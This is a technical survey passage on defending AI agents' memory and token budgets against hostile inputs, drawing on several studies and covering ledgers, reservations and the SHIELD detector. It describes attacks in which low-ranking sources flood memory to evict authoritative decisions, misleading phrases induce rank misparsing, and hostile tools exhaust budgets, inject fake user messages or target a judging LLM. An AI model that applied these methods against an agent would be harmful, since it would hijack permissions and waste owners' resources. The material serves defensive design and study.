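An agent that totals a list of payments needs to remember only the running total, however long the list is. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) studies a harder task. An agent reads a log of events that grant or withdraw a service's permission to write to a resource, and must say whether the service may write now. Permissions can expire, and some depend on group membership or an open change window. The sources of grants and withdrawals have three ranks, from the security office down to the operations console. A grant or withdrawal takes effect only if its source ranks at least as high as the source of the decision in force.

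With six services and four resources, the agent has 24 permissions. If we leave out groups, windows and expiry dates, 24 bits are enough to record which permissions are in force. To process further events, the memory needs 62 bits, because it must also store the rank behind each decision. Nobody asks for the rank, but the agent needs it to decide whether the next event takes effect. Groups and windows raise the total to 110 bits, however long the log gets. A log of only 256 events takes about 7,000 tokens.

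The memory can also store this state as ordinary log lines by keeping the last event that took effect for each item. Guo and Guo prove that a reader who applies the rules to these lines will answer every question correctly. The event to keep is not always the most recent one. If the console tries to withdraw a permission that the security office granted, the withdrawal has no effect and the memory should keep the grant.

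Choosing lines by their content alone fails badly. This includes matching keywords, measuring similarity to the question, and having a model rate each line's importance separately. Suppose a permission has *m* events of equal rank that alternately grant and withdraw it, and the memory keeps *b* lines chosen without regard to order. Averaged over a pair of logs that differ only in the order of the last two events, the error is at least

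1/2 − *b*/(*m* − 1).

With *m* = 65 and *b* = 2, this is 47%, barely better than guessing, even for a perfect reader that is given the time of each line in memory. In Guo and Guo's tests, three such rules were wrong in 48% to 50% of cases, while keeping the last event that took effect gave no errors.

Keeping the newest lines is no safer when sources have different ranks. If the security office decides on a permission and the lower-ranking console then sends enough events about it to fill the memory, the line recording the decision is lost. The console's events have no effect on the permission, but the reader can now only guess its status. A low-ranking source could do this deliberately.

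### When explicit state beats the full log

Guo and Guo also built a working version of this memory. Qwen2.5-14B read each line separately and converted it into a structured update. An ordinary program applied the updates according to the rules, and a second model call answered the question from the resulting state. Qwen2.5-14B parsed 35,743 of 35,744 event lines correctly.

When the same model had to maintain the record itself, its accuracy after 256 events was 50%, no better than guessing. Only 8 of 80 records still mentioned the permission in question, because the model had dropped items it classified as inactive. It had not run out of space, since its final records used an average of 171 of the 256 available tokens.

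The table compares reading the full log with reading the state the program built. Accuracy here is the average of the scores on permissions the agent should approve and on those it should deny.

| Reader | Events | Full log | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning over the log | 256 | 64% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 256 | 85% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 256 | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,024 | 55% | 92% |
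| gpt-oss-120b | 256 | 95% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,024 | 87% | 99% |

All these logs fit in the models' context windows, so the errors come from failing to track the state, not from missing text. Guo and Guo define a reader's horizon as the shortest log at which the state leads by at least 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval above zero. The horizon is at or below 256 events for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. For gpt-oss-120b, it is around 1,024 events, though this is uncertain because the lead was 12 points in one run and 9 in another. They did not test proprietary frontier models as readers, and those models' horizons may be much longer.

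Building explicit state also uses tokens, about 117,000 for a 256-event log, or 12,000 with prompt caching, while reading the log once uses about 7,000. After about 19 questions, or about two with caching, building the state uses fewer tokens in total than rereading the log for each question. Guo and Guo also tried keeping the whole log and retrieving every line relevant to a question. This was about as accurate at 256 events, but it requires an archive that grows with the log.

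The logs were synthetic, each line made sense on its own, and people had supplied the rules for which entry replaces another. A debugging session has no such rules, so the result applies mainly to records with clear updates, such as permissions, inventories and task lists.

### Errors that later events do not correct

If the parser misreads a grant as a withdrawal, the error often lasts only until the next event that takes effect on that permission. A mistake about rank can last much longer. If the parser attributes a console event to the security office, the event overrides the genuine decision, and later console events rank too low to correct it.

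Guo and Guo simulated a parser that missed 10% of events and reversed the decision in another 5%. With only one rank, the final answer was wrong 13.6% of the time, whether the alternating chain had 3, 9 or 33 events. They then used three ranks, had the parser misread the rank in 6% of events, and placed lower-ranked events after a decision by the top-ranked source. The error rate was 24% with two lower-ranked events, 37% with eight and 70% with 32.

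An outsider with a low rank could therefore cause a wrong decision by sending many events that should have no effect. The smaller parsers also tended to make the same mistake whenever they saw the same wording, so an attacker who found one misleading phrase could reuse it. The near-perfect parser would be much harder to exploit this way, but Guo and Guo did not test it on hostile lines.

### Input chosen after seeing earlier answers

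Many compact memories in ordinary software use random choices to keep errors rare. Their guarantees often assume that the input does not depend on those choices. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by using earlier answers to choose what to send next.

A linear sketch summarises a long list of numbers by storing a few weighted sums, so some different lists must produce the same sums. A sketch that stores only the sum of two numbers, for example, can't distinguish 5 and −5 from 0 and 0. If the weights are random, a list chosen in advance is unlikely to cause a serious error, but an attacker who sees the sketch's answers can learn enough about the weights to find a list that does. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, prove that such an attack works against every linear sketch that estimates a list's Euclidean norm, the square root of the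 sum of its squares. The attack takes a polynomial number of queries, even if the sketch stores almost as many numbers as the list. According to *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026), the attacker can send the queries in batches and needs at most one batch for each number in the sketch.

The number of queries the attack needs depends on the sketch. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can break the usual version of CountSketch, which finds unusually large entries, using about as many queries as there are numbers in the sketch. The paper's modified version withstands a number of queries that grows with the square of the sketch's size.

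A Bloom filter records which items a program has seen. It never misses a stored item but sometimes reports one it has not stored. In *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2014), Naor and Yogev prove that filters can resist adaptive queries if and only if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without them, an efficient attacker could break any non-trivial filter of *m* bits and minimum error rate ε with a number of queries proportional to *m*/ε². For 10,000 bits and a 1% error rate, that is on the order of 100 million queries. Modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, so a filter designed with a secret key can be safe against an attacker with limited computing power.

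Ben-Eliezer and colleagues protect a different class of memories in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020). Their method, sketch switching, runs several independent copies of an algorithm but reveals answers from only one at a time. It repeats the same answer until the estimate has changed substantially, then gives a new answer and switches to an unused copy, so the attacker learns very little about the remaining copies. *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (2023) lists counting distinct items and finding frequent items among the uses of sketch switching.

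The number of copies needed depends on how often the true answer can change substantially. A count that never falls can increase by 10% about 145 times between one and a million. *$L_p$ Sampling in Distributed Data Streams with Applications to Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives a version of the method whose threshold is an eighth of the allowed error, so keeping the error within 10% would require about 1,100 copies. If the count could also fall, an attacker could make it rise and fall repeatedly until the copies ran out.

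An agent's memory meets some of these assumptions. Someone who runs a tool can see the agent's later requests and adapt to them, but someone who posts a web page and gets no feedback cannot. The Bloom filter result applies directly if the harness uses a Bloom filter to avoid revisiting web pages. An attacker who controls the links and sees which ones the agent follows could look for addresses that the filter wrongly marks as visited.

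A summary written by a model is not linear, so Hardt and Woodruff's proof does not show that an attacker can break it. Sketch switching does not protect it either, because that method needs a fixed numerical question and independent random errors, and several summaries by the same model could all omit the same rule. Xu and colleagues' recall bound does apply, since it holds for any method of compression. Adaptive input can't break the access-control memory that keeps the last effective event, as long as the parser is correct and every item fits, because that memory makes no random choices for an attacker to discover.

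### Competing for what the memory keeps

A size limit stops hostile input from enlarging the memory, but the input can still take space from useful content. In the example with 1,000 blocks, suppose an attacker adds 9,000 more that the agent can't distinguish from the originals. If the agent has room for 100 and chooses at random, the chance that it keeps a particular original falls from 10% to 1%, while the memory stays at 25,600 bits.

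An access-control memory has the same problem if outsiders can introduce new items to track. Guo and Guo analysed a store with room for *C* records. If it evicts the record that has gone longest without an event, it loses an untouched record once events about *C* other items have arrived. With room for 32 records, an attacker needs only 32 such events. Under random eviction, an untouched record has a 36% chance, or (31/32)^32, of surviving 32 evictions and a 4% chance of surviving 100.

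Eviction can also create a permission that nobody with authority granted. Suppose the security office withdraws access and later events push the record of that decision out of the store. If the operations console, which ranks lower, then grants access, the grant takes effect, even though it would have had no effect with the full record.

In tests without an attacker, a store of 32 records gave the same accuracy as an unlimited one, 80% with one reader and 84% with another. With 8 or 16 records, accuracy fell to between 55% and 61%.

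### Reserving space for each source

Reserving part of the memory for the user's messages leaves less room for everything else. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 original blocks came from the user and the harness reserves 50 of the 100 places for them. All 50 survive, however many blocks the attacker adds. The other 950 originals compete with 9,000 hostile blocks for the remaining 50 places, so each has about a 0.5% chance of surviving, half of what it had without the reservation.

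Separate quotas for each website would protect honest sites from a hostile one, but, as described earlier, an attacker can get around them by using many domain names. Quotas also leave space unused when a site has little to store.

### Protecting essential facts

A harness can also store particular facts where ordinary eviction can't remove them. In Chen's tests, pinning rules outside the summary prevented most violations after compaction. This protection works only if the essential facts fit in the reserved space and the harness can identify them. If the contents of a tool result could give it protected status, attackers would compete for that space too, so only the user or owner should be able to assign it.

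Reserving a fixed place in memory for each tracked permission can use space more efficiently than a general store, where each record must also include the permission's name. In Guo and Guo's simplified case with 24 permissions, a memory with half the required bits can track 12 permissions in fixed places, but only five in a general store filled as the agent runs. The fixed design fails at least one test on 42% of permissions, compared with 63% for the general store. No memory of that size could get below 23%. This calculation assumes random permissions, and the fixed design requires a list of them in advance.

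For permissions, the harness should also treat a missing record as unknown once the store has evicted anything. It could then refuse a low-ranking grant until someone with authority confirms it. This would prevent the false permission described above, but an attacker could cause many refusals by repeatedly filling the store.

### Keeping references to an external store

Like Memex, Xu and colleagues' system VISTA archives bulky material and can recover exact copies of it. It leaves a short handle in the context for each archived item. In the example with 1,000 blocks, each handle needs at least 10 bits. At that size, all the handles and one recovered block take 10,256 bits, so a memory of 25,600 bits can recall any block with certainty instead of at most 10.4% of the time.

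The handles eventually fill the memory. With more than 2,048 blocks, each handle needs 12 bits, and space runs out at about 2,100 blocks. Real handles are larger because they include a summary and a file path. VISTA can group many blocks under one handle, which slows this growth, but the agent then has to search within the group. The archived text also takes up disk space. If the store has a quota, the harness must eventually refuse new material or delete text that the agent may need to answer a later question.

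VISTA improved results, and not only because it allowed exact recall. On LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 long tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 17 with an ordinary agent loop and 38 with VISTA. It still solved 34 when VISTA could not recover archived text. Recovery mattered more on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research questions, where removing it reduced accuracy from 58.0% to 43.3%.

VISTA also shows the agent how many tokens each block uses. Without this information, the agent solved only 28 of the LOCA-Bench tasks, and it archived material far more often while recovering less. When models estimated total size from the text alone, their median errors ranged from 43% to 84%. Showing the sizes could help an agent archive an oversized hostile result instead of something it needs.

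How an agent finds archived material also affects how many steps a search takes. Zhao and colleagues consider an agent that follows a chain of *k* references among *n* entries. With direct addresses, it needs *k* reads. If it must move through the store in order and can't guess ahead, the expected number of steps grows at least in proportion to *kn*, so outsiders who add entries can slow down every search.

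## Budgets enforced outside the model

An agent with a fixed-size memory can still run up a large bill if a hostile tool keeps it working. A program outside the model can prevent this by refusing further calls once the agent has used its budget. Most agent software now offers some limit of this kind, but many don't cap the total cost.

### Limits in current software

According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, lets developers limit the number of turns and the spend in dollars. If the developer sets neither limit, the loop runs until Claude finishes. OpenAI's Agents SDK also has a maximum number of turns and raises an error when a run exceeds it.

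LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, limits steps instead. According to LangChain's reference page for *GraphRecursionError*, the limit prevents infinite loops, and developers can raise it. The default is 25, according to LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*. A step is one round of the program, with or without a model call. If each model call and each tool run takes one round, 25 steps allow twelve tool calls and a final answer.

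Providers also enforce limits on their own servers, where the customer's software can't bypass them. Khan, who compiled the 63 overruns described earlier, lists a maximum reply length at OpenAI, spending limits for organisations or workspaces at OpenAI and Anthropic, and session budgets on Amazon Bedrock. These limits cannot divide one session's budget among several agents or cap combined spending across several providers.

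| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turns or steps | Roughly, the number of model calls | The size and cost of each call |
| Reply length | The output of one call | The input and the number of calls |
| Spending per account | The monthly bill at one provider | One attacked task can use up everyone's allowance |
| Spending per session | The cost of one run | Overruns, if the check comes after the call |

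A turn limit is a poor substitute for a spending limit because the cost of a turn varies widely. Khan ran a retry loop with a budget of about half a cent in three frameworks that limit turns or steps. With an Anthropic model, spending reached almost 14 times the budget.

### Why a check after the call can overshoot

If the harness adds up the cost only after each call, a task can exceed its budget by almost the cost of its most expensive call. Suppose the budget is $1 and the task has spent 95 cents. The harness allows another call because the total is still below $1, and if that call costs 20 cents, the total rises to $1.15. With Claude Fable 5, where a full context window costs $10, one huge tool result could bring the total to about $11.

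Sub-agents that run at the same time can make the overrun larger. If ten of them check the total when it is 95 cents, all ten can start a 20-cent call, raising the total to $2.95.

Khan tested several existing limits on a Claude Sonnet 4 retry loop with a budget of 2 cents. Two of them tracked spending but checked it only after each call, and both exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Khan's own library checks before each call and never exceeded the budget. The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off most of the model's randomness, so they are weaker evidence than 30 varied runs would be. In another 160 runs, which varied more, the library still never exceeded the budget, and it never refused a call it should have allowed.

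### Reserve, dispatch, settle and release

To prevent overruns, the harness can set aside the most a call could cost before making it. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues send every model and tool call through a gateway, a part of the harness that handles each call in four stages:

- Reserve: the gateway counts the input tokens, adds a small margin and the maximum reply length, and sets aside that total, called the quote. If too few tokens remain, it refuses the call.
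- Dispatch: it records that the call is about to start, then sends it. If the connection fails and nobody can tell whether the call ran, the tokens stay reserved and the gateway does not simply send the call again.
- Settle: when the provider reports the actual usage, the gateway charges that amount and returns the rest.
- Release: the gateway checks the result and any side effects before it passes the result to the agent. A result that fails the check still costs tokens, but the agent never reads it.

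Checking the balance and reserving the tokens must happen as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two sub-agents could both find the same tokens free and both reserve them.

Tool calls usually cost no model tokens themselves, so the gateway limits their number, running time and result size separately.

### A fixed task graph with one budget per subtask

Before the task starts, Chen and colleagues' harness builds a graph of subtasks from templates for the kinds of work it supports. For a flight change, the subtasks might be finding the booking, checking the fare rules, changing the flight and confirming the refund. Each subtask has a list of allowed tools, its own token account and a completion test that the agent can't see. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks or change the dependencies between them.

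The harness makes the next subtask available only after checking the previous one against the business application's records, even if a tool or model has already reported success.

When a subtask ends, the harness removes its conversation from the context and passes on a short list of facts and unfinished duties. A program fills in this list from fixed fields, which avoids the extra compute and unpredictability of a model-written summary. If the list is too long, the harness rejects it or follows a preset procedure, so it never silently cuts off a permission or an unfinished duty.

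Each subtask receives its ordinary budget only once, even if it restarts, the plan changes or the agent gets a new identity. The budget has to cover reservations as well as actual use. For example, suppose a subtask makes three calls that reserve 30,000, 32,000 and 34,000 tokens but use only 12,000, 14,000 and 16,000. It uses 42,000 tokens in total. But before the third call, it has used 26,000 and must reserve another 34,000, so its budget must be at least 60,000.

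Chen and colleagues calculate this requirement for subtasks in honest training runs and take the largest value from each task. They start from the 95th percentile of those values, adjust it using prediction errors on tasks left out of the fit, and add 2%. If the first call's quote is larger than this estimate, they base the budget on the quote instead. The method needs at least 19 training tasks under the settings they report, but the smallest of their five test domains had only three, so the budgets for that domain have little statistical support.

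### One call through the ledger

The harness records every token of the overall cap in one of five places:

cap = settled + in flight + subtask accounts + unallocated + recovery credits.

Settled tokens have been used. Tokens in flight are reserved for calls whose token use is not yet final. Subtask accounts hold budgets already granted, and unallocated tokens are available for later subtasks. Recovery credits are for subtasks that fail or run out of budget.

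Suppose the cap is 500,000 tokens, with 50,000 set aside for recovery. A subtask receives 120,000 tokens and makes a call with 10,000 tokens of input and a maximum reply of 20,000. The quote is therefore 30,000, ignoring the small margin. The actual reply has 2,000 tokens, so the call uses 12,000.

| Moment | Settled | In flight | Subtask account | Unallocated | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
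| Start of task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 450,000 | 50,000 |
| Subtask receives its budget | 0 | 0 | 120,000 | 330,000 | 50,000 |
| Call reserved | 0 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 330,000 | 50,000 |
| Call settled | 12,000 | 0 | 108,000 | 330,000 | 50,000 |
| Subtask completed | 12,000 | 0 | 0 | 438,000 | 50,000 |

Every row adds up to 500,000 and no entry can be negative, so the settled amount can never exceed the cap. If the connection fails after dispatch, the ledger stays as it is in the third row until the harness determines how much of the budget the call used.

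This precaution can block useful work. In the example, a subtask with 20,000 tokens left could not make the call, even though the call would use only 12,000.

In the experiments, the recovery pool holds 10% of the cap and allows at most three attempts per run. A subtask can enter recovery when it runs out of budget, when the harness detects repeated failures or lack of progress, or after a temporary fault. All subtasks share the pool, and no attempt refills it, whether it succeeds or fails. The harness starts again with a fresh context built from verified facts. It also checks whether earlier actions took effect, so the agent doesn't, for instance, issue the same refund twice.

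### Results on honest and attacked tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. They compared it with an agent that had the same task graph but no subtask budgets, gateway or recovery.

Without an attack, the budgets made little difference overall. Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens on average, with or without them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 86% with budgets and 83% without, using 1.4% fewer tokens. Success rates in individual domains changed by up to 10 percentage points, but two of those domains had only 20 test tasks.

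The attacks added 128 KiB of text to the conversation up to four times, enlarged one tool result by up to 512 KiB, or replaced up to four tool calls with false timeouts. The table gives Qwen's results for the strongest version of each attack. The amplification factor compares each agent's results under attack with its results without one.

| Attack | Tokens, no budgets → budgets | Amplification factor | Task success |
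|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly added text | 274,700 → 212,800 | 1.53 → 1.18 | 57% → 43% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 → about 211,000 | 5.09 → 1.17 | 3 points lower with budgets |
| False timeouts | 218,300 → 207,200 | 1.22 → 1.15 | 43% → 48% |

The benefit was by far the largest for oversized results, but a simple limit on result size might have achieved most of it. Recovery is the only component that Chen and colleagues tested by removing it.

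Under the added-text attack, budgets cut token use by 22.5% but also reduced success by 14 percentage points. As a result, total tokens per completed task rose slightly, from about 482,000 without budgets to about 495,000 with them. DeepSeek also used fewer tokens with budgets, but completed fewer tasks under the strongest added-text and timeout attacks.

These attacks used fixed text and did not adapt to the budgets. The added-text attack also inserted a separate message labelled as coming from the user, which a tool that only returns results normally cannot do. Chen and colleagues chose the overall cap separately for each model and domain but do not list the values, so the experiments do not show how much an attacker could consume under the guarantee.

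### What the token limit depends on

The limit in *Bounded Autonomy* holds only under these conditions:

- The attacker cannot alter the harness, its ledger or its settings.
- Every model call goes through the gateway, including calls that tools make on the agent's behalf.
- The input count is never too low, and the provider enforces a maximum on all billed output, including hidden reasoning.
- The provider reports actual usage correctly.

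If a call costs more than its quote, the gateway stops the run, but the guarantee no longer covers that run.

Checking whether a subtask is complete also requires assuming that the business application gives the harness accurate records. Chen and colleagues let the attacker change database records that the agent reads, so the harness needs separate, trusted access to the facts it checks.

This makes the full design much better suited to customer service than to open-ended research. An airline can check whether a booking changed, but no database records whether a literature review is complete. A research agent could still use the ledger and reservations without the task graph, which would keep the token limit but lose the protection of verified subtasks.

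### A budget that a program cannot copy

Khan's library, also called Token Budgets, enforces spending limits in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. To make a call, a program must hand over its budget, and it then gets back what remains. To delegate work, it splits the budget among sub-agents. The compiler rejects any program that copies a budget, spends it twice or keeps using it after splitting it.

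Khan tested this protection by running three sub-agents at once. Each reserved 31 units and spent 23, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent.

| Method | Budget | Calls made | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Python counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared Python counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
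| Rust budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one sub-agent change the shared counter at a time. Without the lock, all three sub-agents read a sufficient balance from the counter and started their calls. This approach also worked in Rust, though that test used a shorter prompt.

The locked Python counter kept to the budget as well as the Rust library did, and with 60 units it got more work done. The Rust library split the 60 units three ways, which left each sub-agent with 20, too few to reserve 31. The Python counter could have allowed a second call if one of the refused sub-agents had waited, because 37 units remained after the first call settled. The advantage of Rust is that a programmer who forgets the lock finds out before the program runs. This does not help most projects in Khan's catalogue, which are written in Python.

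The library's default estimates also leave money unused because they typically reserve four to six times the actual cost. In a test with Rig, a Rust framework for agents, a 5-cent budget paid for 22 of 40 tasks. The library reserved around 1 cent per task, so it refused the other 18 with 0.96 cents left. That money could have paid for about five more tasks, since the completed ones cost about 0.18 cents each.

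Better estimates reduce this waste. Khan's adaptive estimator reserved 2.1 times the actual cost at the median. Asking the provider to count the tokens first lowered this to 1.0 to 1.1 times, but added roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Khan states that the library is not meant as a defence against attackers. For Anthropic models, the library estimates the token count from the length of the text and doubles the result. The worst undercount in testing was a factor of 1.88, for complicated tool descriptions, which leaves little room for error. An attacker who controls a tool can write its description and could try to push the undercount past a factor of two. Exact token counts would remove this weakness, but the guarantee would still not cover hidden reasoning. For reasoning models, Khan recommends using the provider's own limits on reasoning and treating the library as a second layer.

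### Charging every parent process

Zhang's Agent libOS lets sub-agents share a budget without splitting it in advance. It charges each action to the process that performs it and to every process above it in the hierarchy, much as nested resource containers limited groups of activities.

Suppose the main agent has a limit of 100 model calls, which includes calls made by its sub-agents and any sub-agents they start. It starts two sub-agents with a limit of 80 calls each. If one makes 80 calls, the main agent and the other sub-agent have only 20 left to share.

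Sharing a budget wastes less than Khan's fixed split because one sub-agent can use what another doesn't need, but it gives less protection under attack. A hostile page could make one sub-agent use 80 of the 100 calls, leaving only 20 for the other, whereas a fixed split would reserve 50 for each.

Before each model call, Agent libOS reserves the maximum number of input and output tokens. If it can't tell whether a call ran, it counts the maximum as used unless it has a better measurement. Chen and colleagues' gateway instead keeps the tokens marked as in flight until it can settle the call. In both systems, those tokens are unavailable for other work.

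Zhang warns that these counters do not record spending. Agent libOS may retry a failed request several times and still count it as one model call, while the provider may charge for more than one attempt. A dollar cap would require reserving budget for every attempt.

### Using up the budget to stop the task

The main objection to budgets, raised earlier, is that an attacker can use up the allowance and stop the task. Suppose a task needs 40,000 tokens and has a cap of 100,000. Without reservations, the attacker would have to waste more than 60,000 tokens to stop it. Reservations lower that threshold. If the last call uses 12,000 tokens but has a quote of 30,000, wasting just over 42,000 is enough to block it.

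Raising the cap to 400,000 tokens would force the attacker to waste more than 342,000, but it would also let the owner lose up to 400,000. The attacker can use up any spare budget that protects the task.

The cap may not limit the owner's loss if the user tries again. The ledger in *Bounded Autonomy* covers one run, so a new run could read the same hostile page with a fresh budget. The owner also needs a limit across runs, which a persistent attacker could also use up.

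Giving each source its own budget can help when the task doesn't depend on the hostile source. In the example with a cap of 100,000, the harness could limit work connected with an unfamiliar tool to 30,000. The remaining 70,000 would be enough to finish the task without that tool, including the final reservation. But the harness would have to track which usage the tool had caused, which raises the difficulties described earlier.

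Budgets by subtask are easier to enforce. In the earlier ledger, an attack confined to one subtask could use that subtask's 120,000 tokens and all 50,000 recovery credits, but not the other 330,000. Independent subtasks could continue, but those that need the attacked subtask's result could not start. No credits would remain to recover from an ordinary fault elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that bounded recovery is very useful against short attacks. Averaged over all attack strengths, it raised Qwen's success from 21% to 58% under added text, from 23% to 64% under oversized results, and from 31% to 55% under false timeouts. It used between 19% and 39% of the recovery credits.

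However, the oversized result appeared at most once per task in these tests, so a restarted subtask received normal results. A real hostile tool could repeat its attack until all three recovery attempts had failed. The harness would then need to drop the tool or find another source for the information.

The third possible response is to return partial results, but current frameworks do not always do so. Anthropic warns that a turn limit must leave room for the final reply, or the run ends with an error and no answer. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi describes a similar problem with the step limit, where the calling program gets an error instead of the work completed so far.

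A harness could reserve tokens at the start for a final model call that writes a report. If the total budget is 100,000 tokens, the context can contain up to 25,000 and the report up to 2,000, the harness would reserve 27,000 and leave 73,000 for the rest of the task. The report could be misleading because hostile text may still be in the context. A list of verified subtasks would be more reliable and would need no model call.

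Someone who wants to compare ten suppliers can still use information on seven. Partial results are much less useful when the agent has cancelled one flight but not booked another, so the harness needs to reserve part of the budget for finishing or undoing changes.

None of these measures can guarantee an answer if the task depends entirely on the hostile tool, because that tool could just not respond, even if the agent had an unlimited budget. In that case, the cap limits the loss without giving the attacker a new way to stop the task. The objection is much stronger for optional sources, such as one web page among many, because a shared budget lets a page that the agent could have ignored stop the whole task.

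### Detecting attacks before they use the budget

The harness could also try to detect an attack before it uses up the budget. Chen and colleagues' gateway looks for simple signs such as identical calls, repeated errors and lack of progress. These checks need no extra model calls, but they may miss an attack that varies its requests.

*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) instead checks a prompt before the target model reads it. It looks for known attacks similar in meaning to the prompt, then searches the prompt for exact pieces of attack text. If neither check finds a match, a separate LLM judges the prompt. When an attack gets through and causes excessive output, the system finds the responsible text, adds it to its collection of attack text and can improve the judge's instructions.

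The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The maximum is 100. All four attacks are designed to make a model produce long replies.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | LLM harm filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

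SHIELD did much better than the perplexity filter on AutoDoS, which uses fluent text. The other attacks contain meaningless phrases that the filter can easily recognise, and it scored slightly higher than SHIELD on EOGen. The experiment tested prompts sent directly to a model, so it does not show whether SHIELD would detect a tool that gradually draws an agent into a loop. Other monitors missed nearly all such attacks in *Beyond Max Tokens*.

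SHIELD also slows legitimate requests, because they have to pass all three checks. These take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds, or about 1.8 seconds in total. Checking every tool result this way in a fifty-call run would add almost a minute and a half.

Sivaroopan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target the judging LLM. They propose keeping it separate from the main model and giving it a strict token limit. If it reaches the limit, the system can treat the prompt as suspicious. A legitimate prompt that is hard to judge could therefore trigger a false alarm.

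New attacks can also create extra work, because SHIELD repeatedly runs parts of them on a copy of the target model to find the cause. Its collection of known attacks has no size limit, so an attacker who keeps producing new variants could make it grow, causing the same storage and search problems as an agent's persistent memory. Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates but leave this to future work.

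Detection is most useful when combined with a budget. If the detector misses an attack, the budget still limits the loss, and an early alarm leaves more of the budget for useful work. After an alarm, the harness could cut the suspected tool's allowance, for example from 30,000 tokens to 5,000, instead of stopping the task. A false alarm would then restrict a benign tool without immediately blocking it.
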